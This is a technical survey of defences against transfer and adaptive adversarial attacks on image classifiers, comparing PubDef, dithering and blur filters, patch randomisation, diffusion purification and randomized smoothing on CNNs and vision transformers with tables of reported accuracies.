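The averages within groups are hard to compare. Each of the two adversarially trained groups had four models, so about 23% of the pairs came from the same source model, compared with 8% for the twelve standard models. Two attacks on the same network will probably resemble each other even if attacks on different networks don't. The 0.17 is better evidence because every pair comes from two different models.

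They also looked for the main directions in which the perturbations for three images varied. About 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in each adversarially trained group. This is less striking than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would suggest, because 44 attacks can vary in at most 43 directions.

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation works worst for standard models. These models' perturbations have little in common, yet a model trained on a single corruption-trained source kept over 80% accuracy against them. The reverse did not hold, so a model seems to gain much more from training on some sources than on others, and the cosines don't explain why.

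### Attackers outside the threat model

White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so the weights must stay secret. PubDef is also vulnerable to query attacks such as Square, which after 1,000 queries per image left it with 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.3% on ImageNet, compared with 67.3% and 57.6% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to each CIFAR-10 image raised PubDef's accuracy against Square to 79.8%, slightly above adversarial training with the same noise, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. The early version of the paper warned that such defences might not stop an attacker who knows about them.

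An attacker with more resources could train a private surrogate. The most worrying choice would be a copy of PubDef itself, since the method and code are public and the source models are free to download. The attacker could then run a white-box attack on the copy and send the resulting adversarial images to the real system. In their July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues warn that a public defence can serve as a surrogate for private defences of the same kind. They didn't test PubDef, but it may be at greater risk than the robust classifiers they tested, because a copy of PubDef has no white-box robustness to hinder the attack.

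PubDef also covers only ℓ∞ perturbations. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test attacks with other limits, such as those that make large changes to a few pixels.

### A later defence that changes the learning rate

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) try to defend against transfer attacks without using any adversarial images. They report that lowering the learning rate during training improves robustness to these attacks by up to 64%. A low rate tends to produce a less smooth model, so an attack built on a smooth surrogate is more likely to fail. Robustness to query attacks instead improves at higher learning rates, by up to 28%.

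The mathematical bound supports this only in part. If the similarity between the two models' gradients stays the same, making the target less smooth raises the bound on transfer. The benefit must therefore come from less similar gradients. The tests used a recent ensemble attack at 8/255, but the ten surrogates had default training settings and the main targets were ResNets. An attacker who also trained surrogates at a low learning rate might do better.

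### Would PubDef work on a ViT?

The evidence on transfer between architectures comes only from a defended CNN. Seven of the 24 ImageNet sources were transformers, and no attack built on them lowered the defended ResNet-50's accuracy below 63.0%. The three training sources may also have included transformers, since several of the listed robust public models are transformers.

A ViT could train on the same images, because they don't depend on the model being defended, but it might learn very little from images made on a CNN. In the July study, PGD images from a standard ResNet-50 rarely fooled an undefended ViT-B at 4/255. Training on images that the model already classifies correctly would barely change it, and might leave it vulnerable to attacks from other ViTs or from OPS.

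A good experiment would start from one pretrained ViT-B and train three PubDef versions of it, one with only CNN source models, one with only transformers, and one with a mixture. Each set of source models should include the same types of training, so that the sets differ only in architecture. The tests should use models published after the sources were chosen, attacks such as OPS and MEF from CNNs and LL2S from ViTs, and budgets of both 4/255 and 16/255. For comparison, the experiment would also need an adversarially trained ViT-B whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

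If the version trained only on CNN sources resisted attacks from new ViTs, that would be strong evidence that the two families' perturbations have a common structure. If it didn't, a defender would need sources from both families as well as from each type of training. The researchers should also test each version against attacks generated on a second copy trained from a different random seed. If those attacks succeeded on most images, anyone willing to pay for one training run could defeat the defence.

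## Dithering, blur and JPEG compression before a frozen transformer

Adversarial training and PubDef both change a model's weights, which isn't always possible. Many developers freeze a large public ViT and train only a small classifier on top, often because other systems rely on the same ViT. They can still filter each image before the ViT processes it. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues tested such filters with DINOv2, a public ViT that Meta trained without labels, in *Dithering Defense* (2026). Dithering followed by blur raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 0.39% to 79.55%, although blur alone reached 69.72%. They built the attacks on the same DINOv2 model without the filter, so the study doesn't test transfer from a CNN.

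### How dithering changes an image

Floyd–Steinberg dithering reduces the number of colour values in an image while keeping the average brightness of each small area about the same. It goes through the pixels row by row, rounds each value to the nearest of $K$ allowed levels, and spreads the rounding error over neighbours it has not reached yet. The neighbour to the right gets 7/16 of the error, the one below and to the left 3/16, the one directly below 5/16, and the one below and to the right 1/16. In a colour image, it processes the red, green and blue channels separately.

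With three levels, the allowed values are 0, 0.5 and 1. A pixel with the value 0.6 becomes 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.1. The algorithm adds 0.04375 to the pixel on the right and 0.01875, 0.03125 and 0.00625 to the three pixels below. These add up to 0.1, so the area's overall brightness stays the same.

If an attacker with a budget of 3/255 raises the first pixel to about 0.612, it still rounds to 0.5, but the pixel on its right receives an error of 0.049 instead of 0.044. If that second pixel's own value is 0.705, its total rises from 0.749 to 0.754, and it rounds to 1 instead of 0.5. The error it passes on changes sign, so the pixels after it may round differently too. Dithering therefore turns the carefully arranged perturbation into a different scatter of dots with nearly the same local average, rather than deleting it.

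Plain rounding discards the error instead. With three levels and evenly spread values, an attacker with this budget could push only about 5% of the values across a rounding threshold. But plain rounding makes whole areas too bright or too dark, which hurts accuracy on ordinary images.

The study uses a Gaussian blur over a 9 × 9 square of pixels, with a standard deviation of three pixels. The blur removes the dithering dots and much of any fine perturbation. By calculation, stripes one pixel wide keep about 5% of their strength, and a wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 10%. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 91%, so a broad perturbation survives almost intact.

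### What the filters achieved

Belousov and colleagues used the smallest DINOv2, with 21 million parameters, to classify objects in Pascal VOC photographs. The attacker had the weights of the ViT and the classifier but ignored the filter, and ran 50 steps at a perturbation budget of 3/255. The strongest attack was SIA, from *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023). It makes several copies of the image, divides each into blocks, transforms every block separately and averages the resulting gradients. The picture stays recognisable because the blocks keep their relative positions.

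| Filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Horizontal flip | 94.76% | 31.45% | 1.18% |
| JPEG | 94.63% | 52.69% | 2.75% |
| Plain rounding, three levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| Blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% |
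| Dithering, three levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |

Blur alone provides 88% of the improvement that dithering and blur achieve together under SIA. Dithering adds 9.8 points without further reducing clean accuracy. The study tried many settings for the number of dithering levels but only one blur strength in this comparison, so a better-tuned blur might make up some of the difference.

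Dithering and blur scored 79.55%, against 79.42% for diffusion denoising, which uses a learned model to remove noise. This lead is too small to be meaningful. The percentages fit a test set of 763 images, which would make the difference a single image, and a second diffusion run in the paper's supplement scored higher, at 79.95%. Dithering and blur have a larger advantage on ordinary images, where they are ten percentage points more accurate than diffusion.

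The number of dithering levels matters a great deal without blur. Dithering with two levels cut clean accuracy to 27.52%, and with eight levels, accuracy under SIA was only 6.42%. Adding blur raised two-level accuracy to 89.25% on clean images and 80.21% under SIA, slightly better than three levels.

Dithering didn't help on every task. When the same ViT had to find matching photographs of Oxford buildings, it scored 75.1% under SIA with blur alone and 71.7% with three-level dithering and blur, on a standard measure of ranking quality. The dots affected larger versions of DINOv2 less. The 300-million-parameter version scored 88.9% under SIA with dithering alone, almost the same as its undefended score on clean images, and adding blur lowered this to 83.2%. Belousov and colleagues suggest that the larger model is already robust to the dots, so blur only removes useful detail. They tested the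 larger models only on retrieval, so we don't know whether the same holds for classification.

### Why averaging gradients defeats many filters

With JPEG compression, the transformer kept 52.69% accuracy under PGD but 2.75% under SIA, though neither attack was designed to account for the compression. PGD calculates gradients for one version of the image, so its perturbation can depend on details that JPEG discards. SIA, like OPS, averages gradients over many altered copies, and a filtered image is much like another altered copy. Because the perturbation is built to withstand resizing, rotation and noise, it often withstands JPEG as well.

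Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call the underlying property gradient consensus. For two filters whose gradients are $g_i$ and $g_j$, they define it as the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2 \lVert g_j \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

If the gradients for a two-pixel image are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the cosine is 0.8 and the consensus is 0.64. Their average is (3, 0), which keeps the change to the first pixel that works through both filters and cancels the change to the second pixel, where the gradients have opposite signs.

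Consensus understates transfer because it squares the cosine. Under an ℓ2 budget, about 10% of the effect transfers at a cosine of 0.1, although the consensus is only 0.01.

The DRIFT defence puts four small convolutional filters in front of a frozen model and picks one at random for each image. Training makes the filters' gradients differ while keeping predictions on ordinary images stable. On ViT-B/16 at 4/255, DRIFT kept 56.74% accuracy against PGD when the attacker had access to the filters and averaged over five random draws per step. JPEG compression kept 0%, and a random sequence of blurs, noise and colour shifts kept 7.31%.

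However, five draws were too few. A further test raised the number to 20, which cut DRIFT's accuracy from 57.62% to 38.57%, and accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws. An attacker who has only the undefended ViT would do much worse, since PGD attacks built on that model left accuracy at 74.66%. The attacks tested included a momentum attack but not SIA or OPS, which would have better tested the claim that the filters block transfer.

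### Older filters protect CNNs better

Filtering images to defend a classifier predates the ViT. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested several filters in front of a CNN, including JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (rounding colours to fewer levels), total variance minimisation (a smoothing method) and image quilting (rebuilding a picture from small pieces of other images). Their best defence stopped 90% of strong black-box attacks. They attributed its strength to randomness and to steps with no usable gradient, but later attacks got around both. *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack* (2021) credits Xie and colleagues with showing that random transformations, such as resizing, also weaken adversarial images.

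Researchers still use some of these filters as baselines. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses bit-depth reduction from eight bits per colour to three and JPEG compression at quality 75. Three bits leave eight levels per colour, which was too many to stop SIA in the dithering study, even with error diffusion.

Mild filters also tend to help ViTs less than CNNs. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) started with images that every model classified correctly. They used PGD at 4/255 to generate adversarial images against each model, then filtered those images before testing them on the same model. The last two columns of the table show the error when the attacker averaged gradients over the five filters.

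| Filter | ViT-B error | ResNet-50 error | ViT-B error, averaged attack | ResNet-50 error, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 median | 97.2% | 61.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 90.2% | 27.9% | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Total variation smoothing | 58.5% | 26.3% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Non-local means | 35.9% | 26.9% | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| Slight crop and rescale | 96.4% | 86.8% | 95.6% | 79.4% |

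JPEG and the small median filter mainly remove fine detail. A perturbation built on a plain ViT relies less on fine detail, so more of it survives. Non-local means did better, perhaps because it averages similar patches from a wider area and can therefore remove coarser patterns. The strong blur in the 2026 study fits the same explanation, since it covers nine times as many pixels as the median filter.

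Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, found a similar gap with much heavier JPEG compression (quality 25) on ten easy ImageNet classes. When the attacker ignored the compression, ResNet-50 kept 99% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 97% at 12/255, while ViT-B/16 kept 90% and 26%. A filter that works at a small budget can therefore fail at a larger one, and the dithering study tested only 3/255.

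### The attacker who knows about the dithering

Dithering masks the gradient, because it rounds every pixel value. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the real rounding step $q$ to compute the prediction of the model $f$, then pretending that the step did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(q(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z J\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = q(x)}$$

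For the pixel at 0.6, the attacker feeds 0.5 into the network, checks whether brightening it would raise the loss, and uses the result to adjust the original 0.6. This is the simplest form of BPDA, a method for attacking defenses that mask gradients.

Belousov and colleagues gave the attacker this estimator and varied two settings: the number of levels the attack rounds to, and whether it rounds at every step or at a random half of the steps. They report results for the most damaging of ten combinations. Under SIA, accuracy with three-level dithering and blur fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%. Without blur, accuracy fell from 75.23% to 69.33% with three-level dithering and from 55.44% to 45.87% with four-level dithering.

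The small drop in accuracy for dithering with blur is weak evidence of robustness. As the paper describes it, the attack simulates the rounding but not the blur, which provides most of the protection. An attacker could easily include the blur, because it is a fixed weighted average with an exact gradient. Putting the same blur in front of the surrogate would steer the attack towards broad patterns that survive it. The test of blur alone, where accuracy fell from 69.72% to 67.37%, has the same weakness, because the attack was designed around rounding, which that defence doesn't use.

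The attack also got weaker when it matched the defence more closely. With rounding at half the steps, accuracy was 81.00% when the attacker used three levels, like the defender, and 77.33% with twelve. When the three-level attack rounded at every step, accuracy was 89.91%. Belousov and colleagues report that rounding at every step left even an undefended model with 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under ordinary SIA. They think it constrains the gradients too much. A likely reason is that, with so few levels, most changes within the budget don't affect the rounded image, so the attacker gets almost no feedback. Because this attack fails on an undefended model, its failure against a defended one isn't evidence that the defence is strong.

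Accuracy behind JPEG can depend heavily on how the attacker approximates the compression. *Keep It Real* tested ResNet-50 behind JPEG at 4/255. Accuracy was 65.68% when the attacker ignored the compression and 18.70% against the straight-through estimator. It fell to 5.19% when the attacker used a small network trained to imitate JPEG, which gave better gradients. For ViT-B/16, the best adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.88%. An attack using a similar network to imitate dithering, followed by the exact blur, would be a much harder test than the one in the 2026 study.

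### Attacks from other models

Anyone can download DINOv2's weights, so an attacker could realistically build an attack on an undefended copy of the target. The attacker may not have the small classifier on top, but doesn't need it to attack the ViT's internal features, which is the kind of attack the retrieval tests used. For a service known to run on DINOv2, the study is a reasonable test of an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

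An attacker with only a CNN is much weaker. In the July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, OPS from ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ViT-B on 8.2% of images at 4/255. Dithering with blur lowers DINOv2's clean accuracy from 94.89% to 90.83%. If OPS did about as well against DINOv2, then even if the filter stopped every attack, it would reduce total mistakes only when more than half of incoming images were adversarial. Against SIA built on DINOv2 itself, the filter reduces total mistakes once about 5% of images are adversarial.

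The filter may also stop a smaller share of the CNN attacks that succeed. Attacks such as OPS probably transfer to ViTs through broad patterns, which the blur does not remove. This could matter a lot at 16/255, where OPS succeeds on most images. Running OPS and a plain momentum attack from ResNet-50 against DINOv2, with and without the blur, would show whether the filter helps against both or only against the weaker momentum attack.

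### Dropping, shuffling and shifting patches

A ViT can process its patches in any order and manage without some of them, so it allows defences that a CNN doesn't. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tests three random changes: swapping the position vectors of some patches, dropping some patches, and dropping parts of the vectors that determine attention. All three gave a better balance between clean accuracy and resistance to query attacks than adding noise or randomly resizing the image.

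The results may not carry over to transfer attacks. Gu and colleagues argue that a query attacker would need too many queries to average out the randomness, but a transfer attacker can average it out on a surrogate without querying the target. Swapping position vectors also leaves the perturbation inside each patch intact. Dropping 30% of the patches removes 30% of the picture and about 30% of the perturbation. In a linear model, losing that much of the perturbation would be like cutting the budget from 4/255 to 2.8/255.

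*STRAP-ViT* (2026) looks for suspicious patch vectors inside the network and applies a random selection from a set of three transformations to them, in random order. It targets visible adversarial stickers, which concentrate the attack in a few patches, whereas a transferred perturbation usually covers the whole image. Only 15 sequences of transformations are possible, so an attacker could average over all of them unless the transformations also have random settings.

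Some ViTs save computation by skipping unimportant patches. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends these models against attacks that make them process more patches. It resizes each image by up to 10% in either direction, crops or pads it back, then applies a median filter and JPEG compression. The resizing moves content near the edge of a 224-pixel image by up to 11 pixels, most of a patch's width, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the patches it was built for. On DeiT-Small, the filters cut clean accuracy from 83.5% to 76.5%.

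Misalignment with the patch grid should hurt attacks built on a ViT more than attacks built on a CNN, which has no such grid. Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image as they build the perturbation, and LL2S drops attention weights inside its ViT surrogate. A fair test of patch-level defences would therefore need to include these attacks, with both ViT and CNN surrogates.

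## Diffusion purification and certified smoothing

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise. It can defend a classifier by cleaning each image before classification, after the system has added enough noise to mask any adversarial perturbation. This stops nearly all attacks that were made without accounting for it. In 2026, however, attacks built on a single CNN or through a different purifier got past it on most images. Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image and can prove that no small change to the image would alter the result. This guarantee holds whichever surrogate the attacker uses, but only for changes much smaller than those in most transfer tests.

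### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which puts a public diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier and trains neither. Given an image $x_a$ that may be adversarial, DiffPure first adds noise up to a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 and 1:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\; z$$

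Here $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 at time 0 to nearly 0 at time 1. The diffusion model then runs backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise. Finally, the classifier labels the result.

For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.15 and used 150 steps. Under the usual noise schedule, this value of $t^*$ works out to be equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 66/255 to each colour value, more than 16 times the largest change an attacker can make under a 4/255 limit.

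They prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, so with enough noise the two are almost impossible to tell apart. But noise also hides the picture. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) puts the trade-off, too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the content. Nie and colleagues also limit how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can be from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

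$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 \leq \lVert \delta \rVert_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)} - 1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The last two terms explain why $t^*$ has to stay small. The bound is never lower than the length of the perturbation itself, though, so it doesn't show that purification removes anything. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

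In those experiments, the fresh noise improved robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a version that ran the reverse process without it had 39.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 70.6% for the random version, although their clean accuracy was similar.

The main practical drawback of purification is that it is slow. On one GPU, it raised the time to classify an ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 from 0.06 to 17 seconds.

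### Attacking a purifier that changes every time

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness as obstacles to computing gradients through DiffPure. Each run uses different noise, so an attack step that helps in one run may do nothing in the next. Standard backpropagation also requires storing the intermediate results of all 150 purification steps.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. The attacker runs the purifier $g$ and the classifier $f$ several times on the same image and averages the gradients:

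$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x J\big(f(g(x;\, \omega_k)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\omega_k$ denotes the random numbers in run $k$. Averaging over the runs cancels much of the effect of any single draw. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs per step because they found that more runs did not lower robust accuracy further.

For the other problems, an attacker can use a surrogate gradient, computed from a function that is easier to differentiate than the real defence. BPDA usually treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged, which suits a mild filter but not a diffusion model, because the diffusion model changes much of the image. A second diffusion purifier that takes only a few steps is a better surrogate. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images by solving a second equation backwards, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

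The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. For the third column, the attacker ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and sent the resulting images to the defended system. For the last column, the attacker ran AutoAttack on the whole system, using the adjoint gradients. DeiT-S is a small ViT.

| Classifier behind DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Attack that ignores DiffPure | Attack on the whole system |
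|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | – | 44.4% |
| DeiT-S | 73.6% | – | 43.2% |

An attack that ignores the purifier has almost no effect, even when the attacker has the exact weights of the classifier behind it. The adaptive attack, which accounts for the purifier, caused DeiT-S to misclassify 41% of the images it would otherwise have got right and ResNet-50 to misclassify 40%, so the transformer was no harder to fool.

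In 2022 these results were well ahead of adversarial training for DeiT-S, which had reached 66.5% clean and 35.5% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues have since trained a small ViT with a convolutional stem to 72.5% clean and 48.1% robust accuracy, and it doesn't need DiffPure's 17 seconds per image. DiffPure still has the advantage that it isn't tied to one kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, while a model adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks fell to 19.2%.

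### Three purifiers in the February 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure and two older purifiers, HGD and NRP, against attacks built on an undefended ResNet-50 at 16/255. HGD is a denoiser trained to make the classifier's internal features or outputs for the denoised image match those for the original. This helps because any perturbation left after denoising can grow as it passes through a network, even if it is too small to matter in the pixels. NRP also learns to match deep features of perturbed and clean images, but without labels.

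The table shows the share of images each system got wrong. The undefended ViT is there for comparison.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | DiffPure | HGD | NRP | Undefended ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 8.7% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 13.3% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 14.5% |
| DIM (random resizing) | 19.9% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 27.5% |
| TIM (smoothed gradient) | 32.3% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 15.3% |
| MEF | 44.3% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
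| OPS | 88.9% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 90.6% |

DiffPure, HGD and NRP offer little protection against OPS. Some of the errors would have occurred without an attack, but the I-FGSM row suggests that such errors are few for DiffPure and HGD, though NRP may have more. Even if all of NRP's 42.3% in that row were ordinary errors, OPS would still have caused errors on 87% of the remaining images.

OPS averages gradients over noisy, transformed copies of the image, much as EOT averages them over a purifier's random runs. Its perturbations therefore have a good chance of surviving the noise DiffPure adds, even though OPS was not designed to attack DiffPure.

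The TIM row suggests a second reason. TIM blurs the gradient before each step, which removes fine detail from the perturbation. Compared with the plain momentum attack, TIM more than doubles the error with DiffPure but hardly changes the error of the undefended ViT. Noise hides fine patterns more thoroughly than broad ones, because a broad pattern covers many pixels and the noise averages out across them. The denoiser is then unlikely to remove what is left of the perturbation.

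Shaar and colleagues give the same explanation for their autoencoder-based attack, whose perturbations are mostly broad patterns. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled DiffPure on 63.9% of images, HGD on 91.3% and NRP on 77.3%. With VGG-16, the rates were 88.1%, 99.4% and 93.7%.

These figures probably overstate what the attack could do within 16/255, because it enforces that limit only with a penalty. Its images from ResNet-50 had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of similarity to the original, of 22.3 decibels, whereas any image within the limit would have at least 24.05. That average corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, although passing an image through the autoencoder without any attack accounts for much of it.

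HGD and NRP are older than the ViT, so the classifiers they protected were probably CNNs. Their results show that an attack crafted on a CNN can get through a purifier, but not how often it would then fool a transformer.

### An attack through one purifier on eight others

In their July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues asked whether an attacker who knows that a system uses a purifier, but not which one, could build an attack using a different purifier. Their attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary PGD with EOT. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 behind DDIM, a diffusion purifier set to only three denoising steps. Each attack ran for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 4/255, averaging over five runs per step. It took 2.3 minutes per image.

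They tested the images on eight other purifiers. The table compares PGDTransfer with plain PGD on the classifier alone and with a version of PGDTransfer that used a simple averaging filter as its surrogate purifier. The last five targets are diffusion purifiers.

| Target purifier | Error without attack | PGD on classifier alone | Attack through averaging filter | Attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
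| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100.0% (white-box) | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

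Wang and colleagues report a mean attack success rate of 80.4%, which includes 87.6% on the classifier with no purifier. The mean for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. Excluding the errors that the purifiers cause by themselves would lower most of the figures only slightly. With DiffPure, the attack succeeded on about 62% of the images that were initially classified correctly.

Both of the attacker's tools from the previous section contribute. BPDA with EOT fooled DiffPure on 15.8% of images and the averaging filter on 77.6%. This fits the idea that BPDA's shortcut fails when a purifier redraws the image. An attack that went through DDIM without averaging over several runs fooled DiffPure on 49.0% of images.

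The result also casts doubt on DiffPure's white-box scores. In 2022, the adaptive attack by Nie and colleagues broke 40% of the images that a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had classified correctly. Four years later, an attack that never used DiffPure's gradients broke 62% at the same budget and, it appears, with the same amount of noise. The two studies used different images and perhaps different ResNet-50 weights. Still, when a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack was usually too weak. The 43.2% score for DeiT-S comes from the same 2022 attack, so it is probably too high as well.

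The July study used the same ResNet-50 classifier in the surrogate and in every target, so it does not show transfer between architectures. The attacker in effect had the target classifier's weights and lacked only the purifier. Wang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifier's role. They argue that a shared classifier doesn't make success inevitable, since attacks through the averaging filter mostly failed against DiffPure. That result shows that the attacker needs a suitable purifier, but not that a suitable purifier would be enough if the target's classifier were a ViT.

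At this budget, plain PGD from ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ViT-B on 1.4% of images. PGDTransfer might do better, because a perturbation that survives a diffusion model probably consists of broader patterns, which ViTs are more sensitive to. Testing a ViT on the existing PGDTransfer images, with and without DiffPure, would easily settle this.

### Diffusion denoising in front of DINOv2

*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2025) reports the most direct tests with transformers, placing a diffusion denoiser in front of three sizes of DINOv2. The attacks had a budget of 3/255 and used the weights of the same DINOv2 model. The tests compared two noise levels, with calculated standard deviations of about 6/255 and 250/255. DiffPure's usual setting lies between them.

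With little noise, the smallest model's clean accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 94.9% without the denoiser. Its accuracy was 46.3% under PGD but only 2.2% under SIA. JPEG compression showed the same pattern in the dithering study, so a learned denoiser at this setting is hardly better than JPEG.

As the dithering study also found, heavy noise blocked the attacks but reduced clean accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 14 points for both the smallest model, to 80.6%, and the largest, to 83.5%, so the bigger transformer handled the altered images no better. Performance dropped more on other tasks, with the largest model's error in estimating the distance to objects rising by 57%.

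Belousov and colleagues also let the attacker include the denoiser in the attack. This weakened the low-noise defence but didn't help against the heavy-noise one. Attacks that passed through the heavy denoiser at every step were harmless even to the undefended model, which suggests that the attack itself was failing. It used a single draw of noise per step, and at that noise level one draw is a poor predictor of the next. PGDTransfer averaged five draws, and an attack on the heavy-noise defence might need many more. Until someone tries that, the defence's apparent robustness is uncertain.

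### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

A defence that has only survived known attacks can fail against the next one, as DiffPure did. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier that returns the label $f$ gives most often when the image carries random noise:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x + z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

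Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance $R$ of $x$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem in this form and credit it to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

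This is because noise blurs the difference between neighbouring images. Adding noise to $x$ gives a cloud of possible images, and a perturbation of length $r$ shifts that cloud by $r$. If the two clouds overlap heavily, any classifier will return each class with similar probability on both. In the worst case, $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The radius $R$ is the value of $r$ at which these two probabilities are equal.

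Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "dog" and the other 10% "cat". The formula gives a radius of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the share labelled "dog" to 75% at worst, so "dog" would still win, but at length 0.64 the two labels could tie.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation, whether with a ResNet-50, a ViT, a copy of the defence or the defence's own weights. No adversarial example exists within the certified radius, so none can transfer. The guarantee doesn't require secrecy, whereas defences such as PubDef do.

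The certificate also works when the operator sees only the altered image. If the certified radius around the received image is 0.64, the classifier assigns the same label to every image within that distance, including the original if the attacker changed it by less than 0.64. That label may be wrong for both images.

The system can only estimate $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies in a sample get the same label, the usual calculation at 99.9% confidence shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about $3.2\sigma$.

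### Certified accuracy with a transformer behind the denoiser

Smoothing needs a classifier that can recognise very noisy images, and ordinary pretrained models can't. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solved this by training a denoiser and placing it in front of the classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form one function $f$.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Their ImageNet classifier was BEiT-large, a transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

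| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds $3.2\sigma$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the picture harder to recognise. The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 percentage points better than any earlier method, but at a radius of 3, specially trained models still did better.

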